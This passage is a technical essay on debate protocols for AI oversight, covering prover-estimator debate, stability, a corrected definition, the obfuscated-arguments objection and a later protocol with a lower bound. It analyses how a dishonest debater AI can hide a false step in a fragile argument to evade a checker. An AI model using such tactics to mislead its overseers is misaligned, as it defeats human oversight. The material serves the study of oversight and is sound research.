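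With six levels of ten subclaims each, Bob can spread his doubt over a million final claims, so his last estimate gives the final claim a 99.9999% chance of being true. The honest Alice earns a millionth of a point per debate. The dishonest one earns the same, except in one debate in a million, where she loses almost a full point. Bob's estimates keep a dishonest Alice from gaining on average, but he is no more likely to find the falsehood than when he picked subclaims at random, which also gave him a one-in-a-million chance.

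### Stability

The problem in this example comes from requiring every subclaim to be true, which lets ten small doubts add up to certainty that the claim is false. Stability limits how much small doubts can change the conclusion.

Let *M* be the rule and *t* the list of correct answers to the *q* subclaims. The split is ρ-*stable* if, for every ε between 0 and 1 and every joint distribution of answers *z* in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

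P[*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*t*)] ≤ ρε.

If Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most one percentage point, his distribution gives the claim a probability that is off by at most ρ points.

For ten true subclaims joined by AND, the smallest possible ρ is 10. The probability that at least one answer is wrong is at most the sum of the ten individual error probabilities, and Bob's distribution in the example reaches that limit. If any six of the ten subclaims were enough to establish the claim, five would have to be wrong at once to overturn it, and the smallest ρ would be 2. In general, the smallest ρ is the optimal value of a linear program, and this value is called fractional block sensitivity in query complexity.

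The growing rewards match this definition. Suppose Bob's estimate for the current claim is wrong by *e*. He can stay consistent by spreading the error over the subclaims, but stability requires his largest subclaim error to be at least *e*/ρ. Alice picks that subclaim, and the next reward is ρ times larger, so Bob loses just as much for the smaller error.

To see that nothing leaks away, let *e*′ be Bob's largest error among the subclaims. An honest Alice with *k* levels left gains at least

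(*e* − ρ*e*′)/ρ^*k* = *e*/ρ^*k* − *e*′/ρ^(*k*−1)

on average. In the next round *e*′ is the error under dispute, and she gains *e*′/ρ^(*k*−1) minus a similar term for the round after. The terms cancel in pairs down to the human judgment, where the last error counts in full. What remains is *e*/ρ^*d*, where *e* is now the error in Bob's very first estimate. By misstating that estimate, Bob saved only *e*/ρ^(*d*+1) of Alice's starting reward. Since ρ is at least 1, lying never pays for him, and Alice earns at least the 1/ρ^(*d*+1) that an honest Bob would have given her.

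This guarantee fails if the protocol sets ρ too low for the argument. With ρ = 2 and six levels, an honest Alice should earn at least 1/128, but if each of her claims is the AND of ten subclaims, Bob can limit her to 1/1,000,000.

### The theorem

The theorem covers questions for which the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a program can check with the help of human judgment. It has two further premises, which apply only when Alice is honest. First, her argument must be ρ-stable at every split. Second, a single strategy available to her must answer every subclaim in the argument correctly. Each premise may fail on a fraction γ of the questions.

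- *Completeness*: there is an Alice who, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against every Bob, however much he computes.
- *Soundness*: for every Alice and every η > 0 there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. A circuit with O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²) gates can compute his estimates, where *n* is the length of the question and each gate may call on Alice's strategy.

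An Alice who is always wrong therefore earns at most η on average, and one who is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.9/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. The gap between the two halves guarantees that truthful answers are rewarded. It also limits her share of wrong answers to 5ε in an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits first. Of this 5ε, 2ε accounts for questions on which one of the premises fails, ε for η, and 2ε for the debaters playing slightly suboptimally.

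Soundness needs neither premise. Even if Alice presents an unstable argument full of subclaims that nobody can answer, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from profiting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability therefore matters for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, the method may reject true answers, but it doesn't reward false ones.

The premise about answering subclaims rules out an easy way to get stability. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, Irving pointed out that algebra can make any problem highly redundant, so that there is always plenty of evidence for every claim. The rewritten argument would be stable, but Alice might not know how to answer questions about it.

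Some stable argument always exists, though it may not save any effort. Alice can take a program that checks the proof in *T* steps and repeatedly halve its computation, as in the PSPACE protocol. Each split then joins two subclaims by AND, so ρ is 2, the depth is log *T*, and the honest payoff is 1/(2*T*). Checking one step at random is at least as good, since it would catch a single false step with probability 1/*T*. The protocol saves effort only if Alice has an argument less fragile than a plain list of steps. For example, if each claim splits into ten subclaims, any six of which are enough to establish it, a tree with six levels has a million final claims but an honest payoff of 1/128.

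### Why a good Bob exists

Bob can't compute the true answers, so in the proof he uses estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth. For a fixed strategy of Alice's, a *test* is any small computation that takes the subclaims, Bob's distribution and one combination of answers, and returns a score between −1 and 1. A test may run Alice's strategy. Bob's estimates are *indistinguishable* from the truth, up to δ, if every test's average score on true answers differs by less than δ from its average score on answers drawn from his distribution. The averages are over the whole distribution of questions.

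This is enough to defeat Alice, because her own choices are tests. Her reward for one split depends on a combination of answers drawn from Bob's distribution. Replacing those answers with the true ones would change her expected reward by less than δ, since otherwise the reward itself would be a test that tells them apart. With true answers, the rule returns the true value of the claim, so the reward measures how far Bob's earlier *p* was from the truth, in a direction and on a subclaim that Alice selected. If she could find his errors more often than chance allows, the way she selects would be a test that his earlier distribution failed. She can therefore gain less than 2δ per round. Apart from these small gains, she is left with the starting reward, which she gets about as often as her answer is right.

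The remaining step is to show that such estimates exist and aren't too hard to compute. The proof uses online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess through many small corrections.

1. Start with a Bob who gives all 2^*q* combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test on which his answers and the true ones differ by at least δ. If there is none, stop.
3. If the true answers score higher on that test, raise the probability of the combinations that score well. If they score lower, do the opposite. Then adjust the numbers so that they are probabilities again, and go back to step 2.

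A general theorem about the method limits the number of corrections to about 4.5 · 2^*q*/δ². The finished Bob consists of the list of tests that came up and the direction of each correction. Given a new question, he applies the corrections in order, running Alice's strategy whenever a test requires it, without needing the true answers.

But compiling the list does require the true answers. Step 2 compares Bob's answers with the true ones across all the questions, which would take exponential time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run". They proved that a good Bob exists but give no way to build him. Developers would have to train a Bob and hope that he comes close. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating him several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a Bob who has adapted to her.

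They also suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked, because a dishonest Alice can't get near 1/ρ^(*d*+1). However, this limit applies only if Bob plays nearly as well as the Bob in the proof, so a high payoff could also mean that training has left Bob easy to fool.

### How much work Bob does

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. This is true in the usual complexity-theoretic sense, where *q* is fixed and only the growth with *n* matters. But the size of Bob's circuit includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), because he has to write down a probability for every combination of answers. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and a 91-digit number for a hundred.

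The error η must also be smaller than the payoff it might hide. With ten subclaims per split, six levels, ρ = 2 and ε = 0.01, η is 0.01/128. In the proof, δ is η/(2*d* + 1), or η/13, and the limit on corrections is about 130 trillion per round. The whole tree has only a million final claims, so Bob would do far less work by having Alice expand all of it.

The comparison improves for deeper trees. Bob's circuit grows with 1/η², roughly as ρ^(2*d*), while the full tree grows as *q*^*d*, so by this bound the protocol eventually saves work if ρ² is less than *q*. Here ρ² is 4 and *q* is 10, so it does save work, but only for trees far larger than a million claims. These figures are upper limits from one proof, and a trained Bob might do well with much less computation. Still, the theorem doesn't show that he can refute a dishonest Alice with little computation in a debate of realistic size.

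### The error in the first version

The June 2025 error came from a faulty definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun replaced the definition and joined the paper as authors.

In the first version, Bob went through the subclaims in order and gave each a *conditional* probability, the probability that it is true given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones. A split was stable if the outcome changed by less than ρε whenever each conditional probability moved by less than ε, whatever the earlier answers had been. This condition does not cover the case where Bob's errors occur together.

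Suppose again that any six of ten true subclaims are enough. Under the old definition with ε = 0.1, each answer can be wrong with probability at most 0.1 regardless of the others. Five or more are then wrong with probability at most 0.16%, so the argument is very stable by that definition. But Bob can also say that subclaims 1 to 5 all fail together with probability 0.1, subclaims 6 to 10 all fail together with probability 0.1, and otherwise all ten hold. Each subclaim is still wrong with probability only 0.1, but the conclusion is wrong 20% of the time.

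The old definition left out this distribution because subclaim 2 is certain to fail once subclaim 1 has failed, so one of the conditional probabilities is off by 1. Alice would rarely have seen this error, because she saw only the conditional probabilities for the answers actually drawn, and in four draws out of five the largest error among them would have been about 0.11.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
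|---|---|---|
| Bob's errors | Each conditional probability is off by less than ε, whatever the earlier answers | Each subclaim's overall probability is off by at most ε, and errors may come together |
| Limit on the change in the conclusion | ρε, with ρ = 1/2 in the main theorem | ρε, with ρ at least 1 whenever errors can change the conclusion |
| Ten true subclaims joined by AND | Not allowed | Allowed, with ρ = 10 |
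| Growth of the rewards per level | 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) | ρ |

The announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrates the old idea with an argument in which Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability and should therefore believe the claim with a higher probability, say 95%. Under the corrected definition, doubt can't shrink this way, because Bob may always put his 10% of doubt on a single scenario in which enough subclaims fail at once. The new theorem compensates by letting Alice use fragile arguments, though her payoff falls by a factor of ρ with every level.

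The correction also weakens an argument that stable arguments are common. Under a theorem from 2025, any argument has a stable version if each human judgment in it has enough independent evidence behind it. The proof uses a method of John von Neumann's for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts, which repeats each part several times and takes a majority vote. Even before the correction, someone had to establish in another way that the evidence was independent, because the protocol doesn't check this. A mistake about independence could make the protocol unsafe, not just less useful.

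Under the new definition, an argument is stable if its conclusion survives the failure of several premises at once, and repeating the premises of a fragile argument through voting doesn't make it stable. If ten claims are joined by AND and each is supported by a vote among eleven pieces of evidence, Bob can suppose that six of the eleven fail together, which raises ρ from 10 to about 18. The evidence may in fact be independent, but the protocol doesn't require Bob to estimate as if it were. Such a requirement would be hard to add, because Bob defeated the hidden falsehood by treating the ten subclaims as linked.

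### Barnes's objection

Commenting on the announcement, Beth Barnes was "really impressed by the technical work" but didn't think the result should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break claims into parts. Barnes also called the paper's title a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, but the 2026 version still has it.

Jacob Pfau asked why and suggested two possible reasons. Barnes might have already known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case most other people who had followed the problem should still learn a lot from the paper. Or Barnes might have thought that a proof that small circuits for Bob exist is too weak to matter in practice. Barnes confirmed the first guess. Barnes's 2020 post on obfuscated arguments had asked how to tell a certain kind of honest argument from an obfuscated one. Ignoring every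 argument that might be obfuscated is enough to get soundness, and the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in that post.

Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment, and according to the announcement, the paper does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. So the two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics, but they differ over which half of the problem was hard. The example with ten subclaims supports Barnes, since a true claim that rests on a long chain of necessary steps earns Alice almost nothing, and the physics arguments of 2020 seem to have had this structure. Pfau also has a point, because this protocol is sound and accepts a well-defined class of true claims.

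Barnes saw two ways in which obfuscation might still be manageable. First, it could be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct on most subjects or because what the debaters know usually has a short, stable justification. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, but also found counterexamples easy to find. One, due to Paul Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated text. Second, a protocol could detect when the debaters would know which part of an argument contains a flaw if it had one. Such a protocol would make it possible to trust long, fragile arguments that the debaters understand well, which prover-estimator debate doesn't do.

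Barnes observed that the old definition of stability excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. Irving replied that the honest case requires stability, a compact argument, and an Alice who knows the answers to her own subclaims.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. The proof builds this in by letting Bob's circuit call Alice's strategy. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving said, she will be able to navigate some arguments that Bob can't defend against. Any protocol of this type needs some version of the condition that "B knows what A knows".

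Irving and Barnes both wanted better experiments. Irving thought that debate studies since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Barnes preferred experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate and must reach the right answer very reliably to large samples of shallow debates that beat some baseline by a significant margin. Pfau proposed questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like, which is why the questions would be a useful test of how often stable arguments exist.

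### Open problems in the paper

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability a critical requirement and ask when it can be met, both for natural classes of problems and in debates too messy to formalize. A related question is whether any protocol could work without stability. The ten-subclaim example shows that prover-estimator debate can't, but a different protocol might use something that Bob ignores in this one.

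They also suspected that average-case guarantees were the best possible, and asked for a precise statement of why. The worst-case protocol of Li and colleagues shows that the suspicion was wrong for this class of problems. Their earlier construction of Bob depends on averages because he only has to fool tests over the whole distribution of questions. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob doesn't need to estimate anything about the truth of the subclaims.

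The last question is how small Bob's circuit can be if the stability of the argument is held constant. The proof gives an upper bound on the size, but nobody knows how much of that size is necessary. The paper proposes looking for lower bounds in two settings. The first is relative to an oracle, where one counts queries. The second is *fine-grained* complexity, which tries to determine the exact running time a problem needs, usually by assuming that some well-studied problem has no faster algorithm than the known ones.

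The most widely used of these assumptions is no longer available. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, held that for some constant *c* > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) on formulas with *n* variables. (In 3-SAT the formula is a list of conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three variables has a stated value.) Lance Fortnow describes its refutation by OpenAI in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog that he writes with Bill Gasarch. The new algorithm takes time

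2^(O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, though only just. For a million variables, log log *n*/√log *n* is still about 0.97, before counting the constant hidden in the O. The strong form of the hypothesis, which concerned conditions with more than three variables, fell at the same time.

A proof that Bob needs a large circuit if ETH holds would therefore establish nothing. The proof could assume a different conjecture. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints a two-year-old note on two candidates. One is that no algorithm can take substantially fewer than *n*² steps to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers. The other is that no algorithm can take substantially fewer than *n*³ steps to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a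 network of *n* points. The note could offer little evidence for either except that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, and ETH had that kind of support too. Lower bounds relative to an oracle avoid this weakness, because they count how many times Bob and the judge must consult human judgment and assume nothing about how fast anyone can compute.

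## Sensitivity of arguments to single errors, and the cost limit it sets

The smallest ρ that satisfies the stability condition in prover-estimator debate is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument step. This quantity comes from query complexity, which studies how much of an input an algorithm must read. In October 2026, Li and colleagues used this connection to design a simpler debate protocol for the same class of problems. They also proved that, on a given argument, no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can catch a false answer with much less work.

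### Blocks and weights

Suppose Alice splits a claim into *q* subclaims and answers each one, and a rule turns her answers into a verdict on the claim. A set *B* of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all her answers on *B*, and no others, changes the verdict. For example, if a claim needs two favourable studies out of three and all three are favourable, any two studies form a sensitive block, but a single study doesn't.

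Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that one can place on sensitive blocks without overloading any subclaim:

maximize Σ_*B* *w*_*B*, where every *w*_*B* ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

In the example, each of the three pairs can have weight 1/2. Every study belongs to two pairs, whose weights sum to 1, and the total weight of all three pairs is 3/2.

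This is a linear program, and like every linear program it has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights on the subclaims instead:

minimize Σ_*i* *t*_*i*, where every *t*_*i* ≥ 0 and the weights of the subclaims in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Giving each study 1/2 satisfies this, and the total is again 3/2. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. The two optimal totals are always equal, so finding a weighting of each kind with the same total proves that both are optimal. According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), a close relative of the dual appeared in 2008 as a measure of how many queries a randomized verifier needs, and researchers defined the block version in 2013.

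The link to stability comes from treating the block weights as probabilities. Suppose Bob doubts each subclaim with probability at most ε, and let *u*_*B* be his probability that exactly the answers in *B* are wrong. The numbers *u*_*B*/ε then satisfy the constraints of the first program, so his probability that the verdict is wrong is at most ε times the fractional block sensitivity. For the converse, take the best block weights, with total *F*, and suppose Bob believes that exactly one block has failed, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. He then doubts each subclaim with probability at most 1/*F* but is certain that the verdict is wrong, so no ρ below *F* can satisfy the stability condition. Thus 1/ρ is the smallest doubt per subclaim that can make Bob certain the verdict is wrong.

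### Three arguments

If a claim needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true, and they all are, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Each of these blocks can have weight 1 in the first program, and each subclaim must have weight at least 1 in the dual. Both totals are *q*, so ρ = *q*.

Li and colleagues contrast this with a claim from quantitative social science. An AI system has written a research paper that relies on a statistical modelling assumption, which counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. A majority is 50, so at least 17 of the 66 would have to fail a condition to change the verdict. In the dual, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the first program,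 the 66 papers are arranged in a circle and every run of 17 neighbours gets a weight of 1/17. Each paper lies in 17 of the 66 runs, and the total is again 66/17.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, each of those 50 is a sensitive block by itself, and ρ = 50.

A judge who wanted to be certain would have to check 50 supporting papers in either case. The cases differ in how easily a random check exposes a lie. If the assumption is unjustified, at least 17 of the 66 papers fail, so checking one at random finds a failure at least about 26% of the time. With 50 claimed papers, there may be just one failure, and a random check would find it 2% of the time.

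ρ can be large only if an argument has many places where a few errors would be enough to undermine it. If a claim rests on a single subclaim, ρ = 1, because Bob knows which subclaim to check.

### The protocol

The protocol uses a rule, a depth *d* and a limit ρ that everyone knows in advance.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers all of them. If the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
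3. Bob solves the dual program at her answers. If the total is above ρ, her argument is too sensitive and she loses.
4. Otherwise, he picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*_*i* divided by the total, and the debate returns to step 2 with Alice defending her answer to that subclaim.
5. After *d* splits, a person answers the last question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Bob can't defeat a sound argument by falsely calling it too sensitive, because the judge can check that objection with arithmetic, without asking anyone. When the objection is true, Bob can prove it by listing block weights that add up to more than ρ.

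Bob checks each claim with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose a drug is worth approving if the factory is clean and at least two of three trials succeeded, and Alice claims that the factory is clean and all three trials succeeded. The factory claim needs a weight of 1 and each trial claim 1/2, for a total of 2.5, so Bob checks the factory 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. If the factory is dirty, he finds out with probability 40%, and if two trials failed, he checks one of them with the same probability. If he chose evenly among the four claims, he would find a dirty factory only 25% of the time.

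### Why a false answer gets caught

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and has passed both checks. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Because she passed the first check, the rule gives the wrong verdict on her answers. It gives the right verdict on the correct answers, which differ from hers exactly on *B*, so *B* is a sensitive block.

The dual weights on *B* therefore add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ because Alice passed the second check, so Bob picks a subclaim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, one level further down. After *d* levels, with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), she is defending a wrong answer to the last question, in which case the person's answer exposes the error.

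Bob never has to know which subclaims are false. An honest Alice, however, must be able to answer all *q* subclaims at every level she visits, which is the same condition as in prover-estimator debate.

An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer, even if the chance of catching a false answer in one debate, ρ^(−*d*), is small. With 99 subclaims per split, ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/1,024, and about 4,700 debates catch it with probability 99%. The full tree has 99⁵ final questions, or about 9.5 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar comparison for training, where the developer has to wait for about ρ^*d* debates, instead of *q*^*d*, before one catches a lie.

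The saving depends heavily on the margin by which the evidence supports each claim:

| Each claim rests on | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 subclaims, all necessary | 99 | 9.5 billion |
| A majority of 99, with 50 in favour | 50 | 312.5 million |
| A majority of 99, with 66 in favour | 66/17 | 882 |
| A majority of 99, with all in favour | 99/50 | 30 |

These counts assume that the person who answers the last question is always right. If people got 1% of these questions wrong, an honest Alice would lose about 1% of the time, roughly ten times the guaranteed minimum of 1/1,024 for a dishonest Alice, and a single loss would no longer prove she was dishonest.

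### What improves on estimating probabilities

The proof above applies to each question separately, unlike the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average over questions. The bound of ρ^(−*d*) therefore also holds for a false claim about the password code.

Bob's job is also much easier, because he no longer needs estimates tailored to a particular Alice. He solves a linear program and makes a weighted random choice, and this works against every Alice. In general the dual has one constraint for each sensitive block, and there can be up to 2^*q* − 1 blocks. With ten subclaims, that is at most 1,023 constraints, which are easy to list, but with 99 there can be far too many. For a simple count of supporting papers, Bob can skip the program and divide the number of supporting papers by the number that would have to fail.

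Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, whereas prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium. For Alice, this is true in the strict sense if she has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims, because she then wins every debate. For Bob, it is true in a weaker sense. Sampling by the weights guarantees him a chance of ρ^(−*d*) against every lie, but he does better by going straight to a lie if he recognizes it.

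The condition about Alice matters because if she knows the right answer but has only a fragile argument for it, she loses immediately. With a false answer and an invented stable argument, she might win 1,023 of 1,024 debates. If the debate is repeated thousands of times, the judge rejects both answers, but Alice has no reason to prefer the true one.

The protocol also doesn't make the original problematic arguments usable. In the factoring debate with ten intervals per round, each split is an AND of ten subclaims, so Bob immediately rejects it under any limit below 10. He would do so even if the number were prime, so an honest Alice would need a different argument, such as a short proof of primality.

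### A matching lower bound

To see whether any protocol could do better, Li and colleagues merge Bob and the judge into a single *checker*, which sees the whole tree of claims, can exchange any messages with Alice, and can ask the human-judgment oracle at most *m* questions. Their theorem applies when every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers. In that case, for every such checker, there is a second possible set of human answers that reverses the correct verdict on the top claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

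A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both situations therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions. With five levels and ρ exactly 4 at every split, a checker that always accepts the true claim and accepts the false one at most 1% of the time needs at least 1,014 questions. The protocol uses about 4,700, less than five times this minimum, so there is little room to improve it.

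The proof looks for a place to hide errors where the checker seldom looks.

1. Suppose the top claim is true, and record how often the checker asks each final question. Call a question's share of the total its attention.
2. Take one split, with sensitivity *F*, and pick a sensitive block at random with probability proportional to its weight in the first linear program. Any given subclaim is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/*F*. On average the block therefore receives at most 1/*F* of the attention, and at least one block receives no more than the average.
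3. At the top of the tree, this gives a block of subclaims with at most 1/ρ of the attention. Repeat the step inside each subclaim in the block, and continue to the bottom. The result is a set *H* of final questions with at most ρ^(−*d*) of the attention. Reversing the human answers on *H* reverses the top claim.
4. A checker with *m* questions asks one from *H* with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*. If it doesn't, it can't tell the two situations apart, because a dishonest Alice can give exactly the replies that an honest Alice would have given if the claim were true.

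The multiplication in step 3 has a precedent in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013), which studies what happens when the output of one function feeds into another. The paper shows that the value of the dual program for the combined function is at most the product of the two separate values, and equals that product under fairly general conditions. Li and colleagues point out that this theory already gives the ρ^*d* scale, and their version adds a checker that sees the tree and can talk to Alice.

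### What the bound takes for granted

The lower bound has four premises, and dropping any of them could make a cheaper protocol possible.

- *Human judgment is a black box.* The checker can learn what people think about a final question only by asking that question.
- *The final questions are all different.* If a claim rests on 99 subclaims that all come down to the same question, one answer settles everything.
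- *The tree is fixed and visible.* Only the human answers change between the two situations.
- *Bob's queries count along with the judge's.* The bound covers their total and doesn't limit either one alone.

The third premise makes the theorem narrower than Li and colleagues describe it in the paper's introduction. They write that ρ^*d* queries are necessary if the best way of decomposing a question has sensitivity ρ at each step, but the theorem concerns one given tree. If a different tree with a smaller ρ supports the same claim, Alice can use it and the debate needs fewer queries. The theorem also doesn't rule out a good argument that isn't a tree of this kind.

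The fourth premise explains why the bound is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks people only one question. To use that protocol on the tree with 99 subclaims per split, Alice would write out all 9.5 billion final answers, and Bob would compare each with his own prediction of what a person would say. In the theory, each prediction is a query to the oracle, so the total is far above 1,024, even though only one query takes up a person's time. Li and colleagues note that this much work is infeasible in most cases. The bound doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem either, since a Bob with unlimited computing power can make any number of predictions.

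The new protocol needs far less work from the debaters but thousands of human answers. If Bob can predict those answers well, he can in principle reduce the human effort too. He holds the 4,700 debates privately with a copy of Alice, judges them by his own predictions, and repeats a debate in front of a person only if it exposes a lie. This assumes that Alice gives the same answers in public as her copy gave in private. Bob still makes thousands of queries, as the lower bound requires, but the person answers only one question.

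### Which real arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues optimistically suggest that all relevant problems might fall into two classes: mathematical proofs, which depend precisely on each step, and scientific knowledge built on noisy evidence, which doesn't. If so, debaters could write every mathematical subclaim in Lean, for a computer to check, and debate the rest.

Long proofs are mostly conjunctions, in which every step must be right, so it makes sense to send them to a proof checker. Yet mathematicians trust very long proofs, which is an old puzzle that Viteri and DeDeo (2020) take up in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*. If each step has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error, and mathematicians trust proofs much longer than that. Viteri and DeDeo examined 48 computer-assisted proofs and four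 texts, including Euclid's *Geometry*, and found networks in which many routes connect one claim to another. In their model of how people form beliefs, a reader who gets 1% of the steps wrong still ends up more than 99% sure of most of the theorems.

This redundancy is less useful in a debate than it sounds. Viteri and DeDeo stress that they are modelling belief, and that a theorem with a logical error might inspire the same confidence. Debate also has to deal with deliberate errors. Suppose a theorem has two separate 100-step proofs, either of which would be enough. If errors are independent and affect one step in a thousand, a single proof fails 9.5% of the time and both fail only 0.9%. But ρ is 100 with either one proof or two. A dishonest Alice puts one false step in each proof, and Bob, who can follow up only one step, has a 1% chance of picking a false one.

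A proof checker avoids the problem by checking every step. It can't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended, so people must still check that.

The hope that arguments fall into two classes is harder to sustain for long conjunctions of human judgments. In the contract example, nobody can write "these clauses are fair to the client" in Lean, and the argument is about as unstable as possible, with ρ around 50 million. Large pull requests are somewhat similar, since one bad function can spoil the whole change. For such tasks, the available protocol is still doubly-efficient debate, with the complete argument written out.

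Arguments from empirical evidence look less sensitive to single errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. Up to a sixth of all the studies could have critical flaws without changing the majority, so ρ is about 4. They expect small constant values of ρ to be typical of empirical science and legal arguments.

Medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, provide a partial test of how sensitive arguments are to single errors. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses after removing trials that were later retracted. A typical meta-analysis lost one trial, about a sixth of its evidence. The direction of the estimated effect changed in 8.4% of cases, and the result gained or lost statistical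 significance in 16.0%. Smaller meta-analyses changed direction more often.

Most of these conclusions survived the loss of a sixth of their evidence, but a sizeable minority didn't. The choice of rule also matters, since conclusions about whether an effect was significant were about twice as fragile as conclusions about whether the drug helped or harmed. These figures don't measure ρ, because Xu and colleagues removed only trials that journals had retracted, whereas stability must hold for the most damaging choice of errors. On the other hand, if the whole conclusion depends on one large trial, ρ may be small, because Bob will check that trial first. ρ can never exceed the number of subclaims, so a meta-analysis of six trials has a ρ of at most 6 at that level.

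The larger values of ρ are likely to come from inside the individual trials. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* reviews studies of the fragility index, the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to stop being significant. Across 18 studies of orthopaedic subspecialties, the median was 3. If changing the outcomes of any three of 60 patients in a trial would remove significance, there are 20 separate groups of three, and ρ is at least 20. If the 66 favourable papers rest on such trials, Bob's guarantee falls from about 1 in 4 to no better than 1 in 78, although the literature as a whole still looks clearly one-sided.

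Conclusions from large samples can be fragile as well. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) describes a hypothetical study whose conclusion reverses when someone drops 0.1% of the data, often fewer than ten data points, and reports finding influential combinations of this kind in real datasets. Its method can find them automatically, which would help Bob when a few identifiable data points drive the result, because he could concentrate on them. His task is harder in the trial where dropping any three of many similar patients would reverse the result.

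Nobody has measured ρ across a large sample of the arguments that AI systems would need to defend, so the claim that empirical arguments are mostly stable rests on examples. A measurement would have to cover every level of each argument, including the data inside each study.

### Getting past the barrier

Li and colleagues end by asking whether any protocol can handle arguments with a large ρ, and they suggest two premises to attack.

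One possibility is to exploit Alice's limited computing power. Step 4 of the lower-bound proof lets a dishonest Alice reply exactly as an honest one would if the claim were true. In the factoring debate this takes her no effort, since she only has to keep saying "no factor". On other subjects, inventing a full set of answers that hold up under questioning might be much harder than giving true ones. Suppose that Alice and Bob both run in polynomial time and can solve the same problems, and that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in some fragile argument. Is there a protocol that accepts her and also catches every equally limited dishonest Alice, with far fewer than ρ^*d* queries by Bob and the judge? Bob's idea of testing a copy of Alice on made-up questions was an attempt at this, but it stalled over how to decide which questions are similar enough to be fair.

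The other possibility is a less opaque judge. The lower-bound proof allows the second set of human answers to differ from the first on any set *H*, but real people's answers are connected. Someone who thinks that a 30-day payment period conflicts with interest after 14 days will probably think the same about a 60-day period. A checker given these connections could infer some answers from others and rule out many of the places where an error could be.

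Classical interactive proofs use the full description of the computation, which for human judgment would mean reading a person's code. Li and colleagues consider that implausible but leave room for a weaker assumption. To make this a well-posed problem, someone has to specify a property of human answers and ask whether it allows a protocol with far fewer than ρ^*d* queries. Chen and colleagues have studied one such property, that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, although their example was a database such as the web.

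## Black-box judgment and proofs with a single prover

If the judge can read a computation's code, Bob is unnecessary. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs, shows that Alice, with unlimited computing power and no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. If she lies, the judge's random questions almost always expose her. Debate reaches the same class, so the reason to add Bob is that debate can handle human judgment and Shamir's method can't.

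### A question about clause (5, 7)

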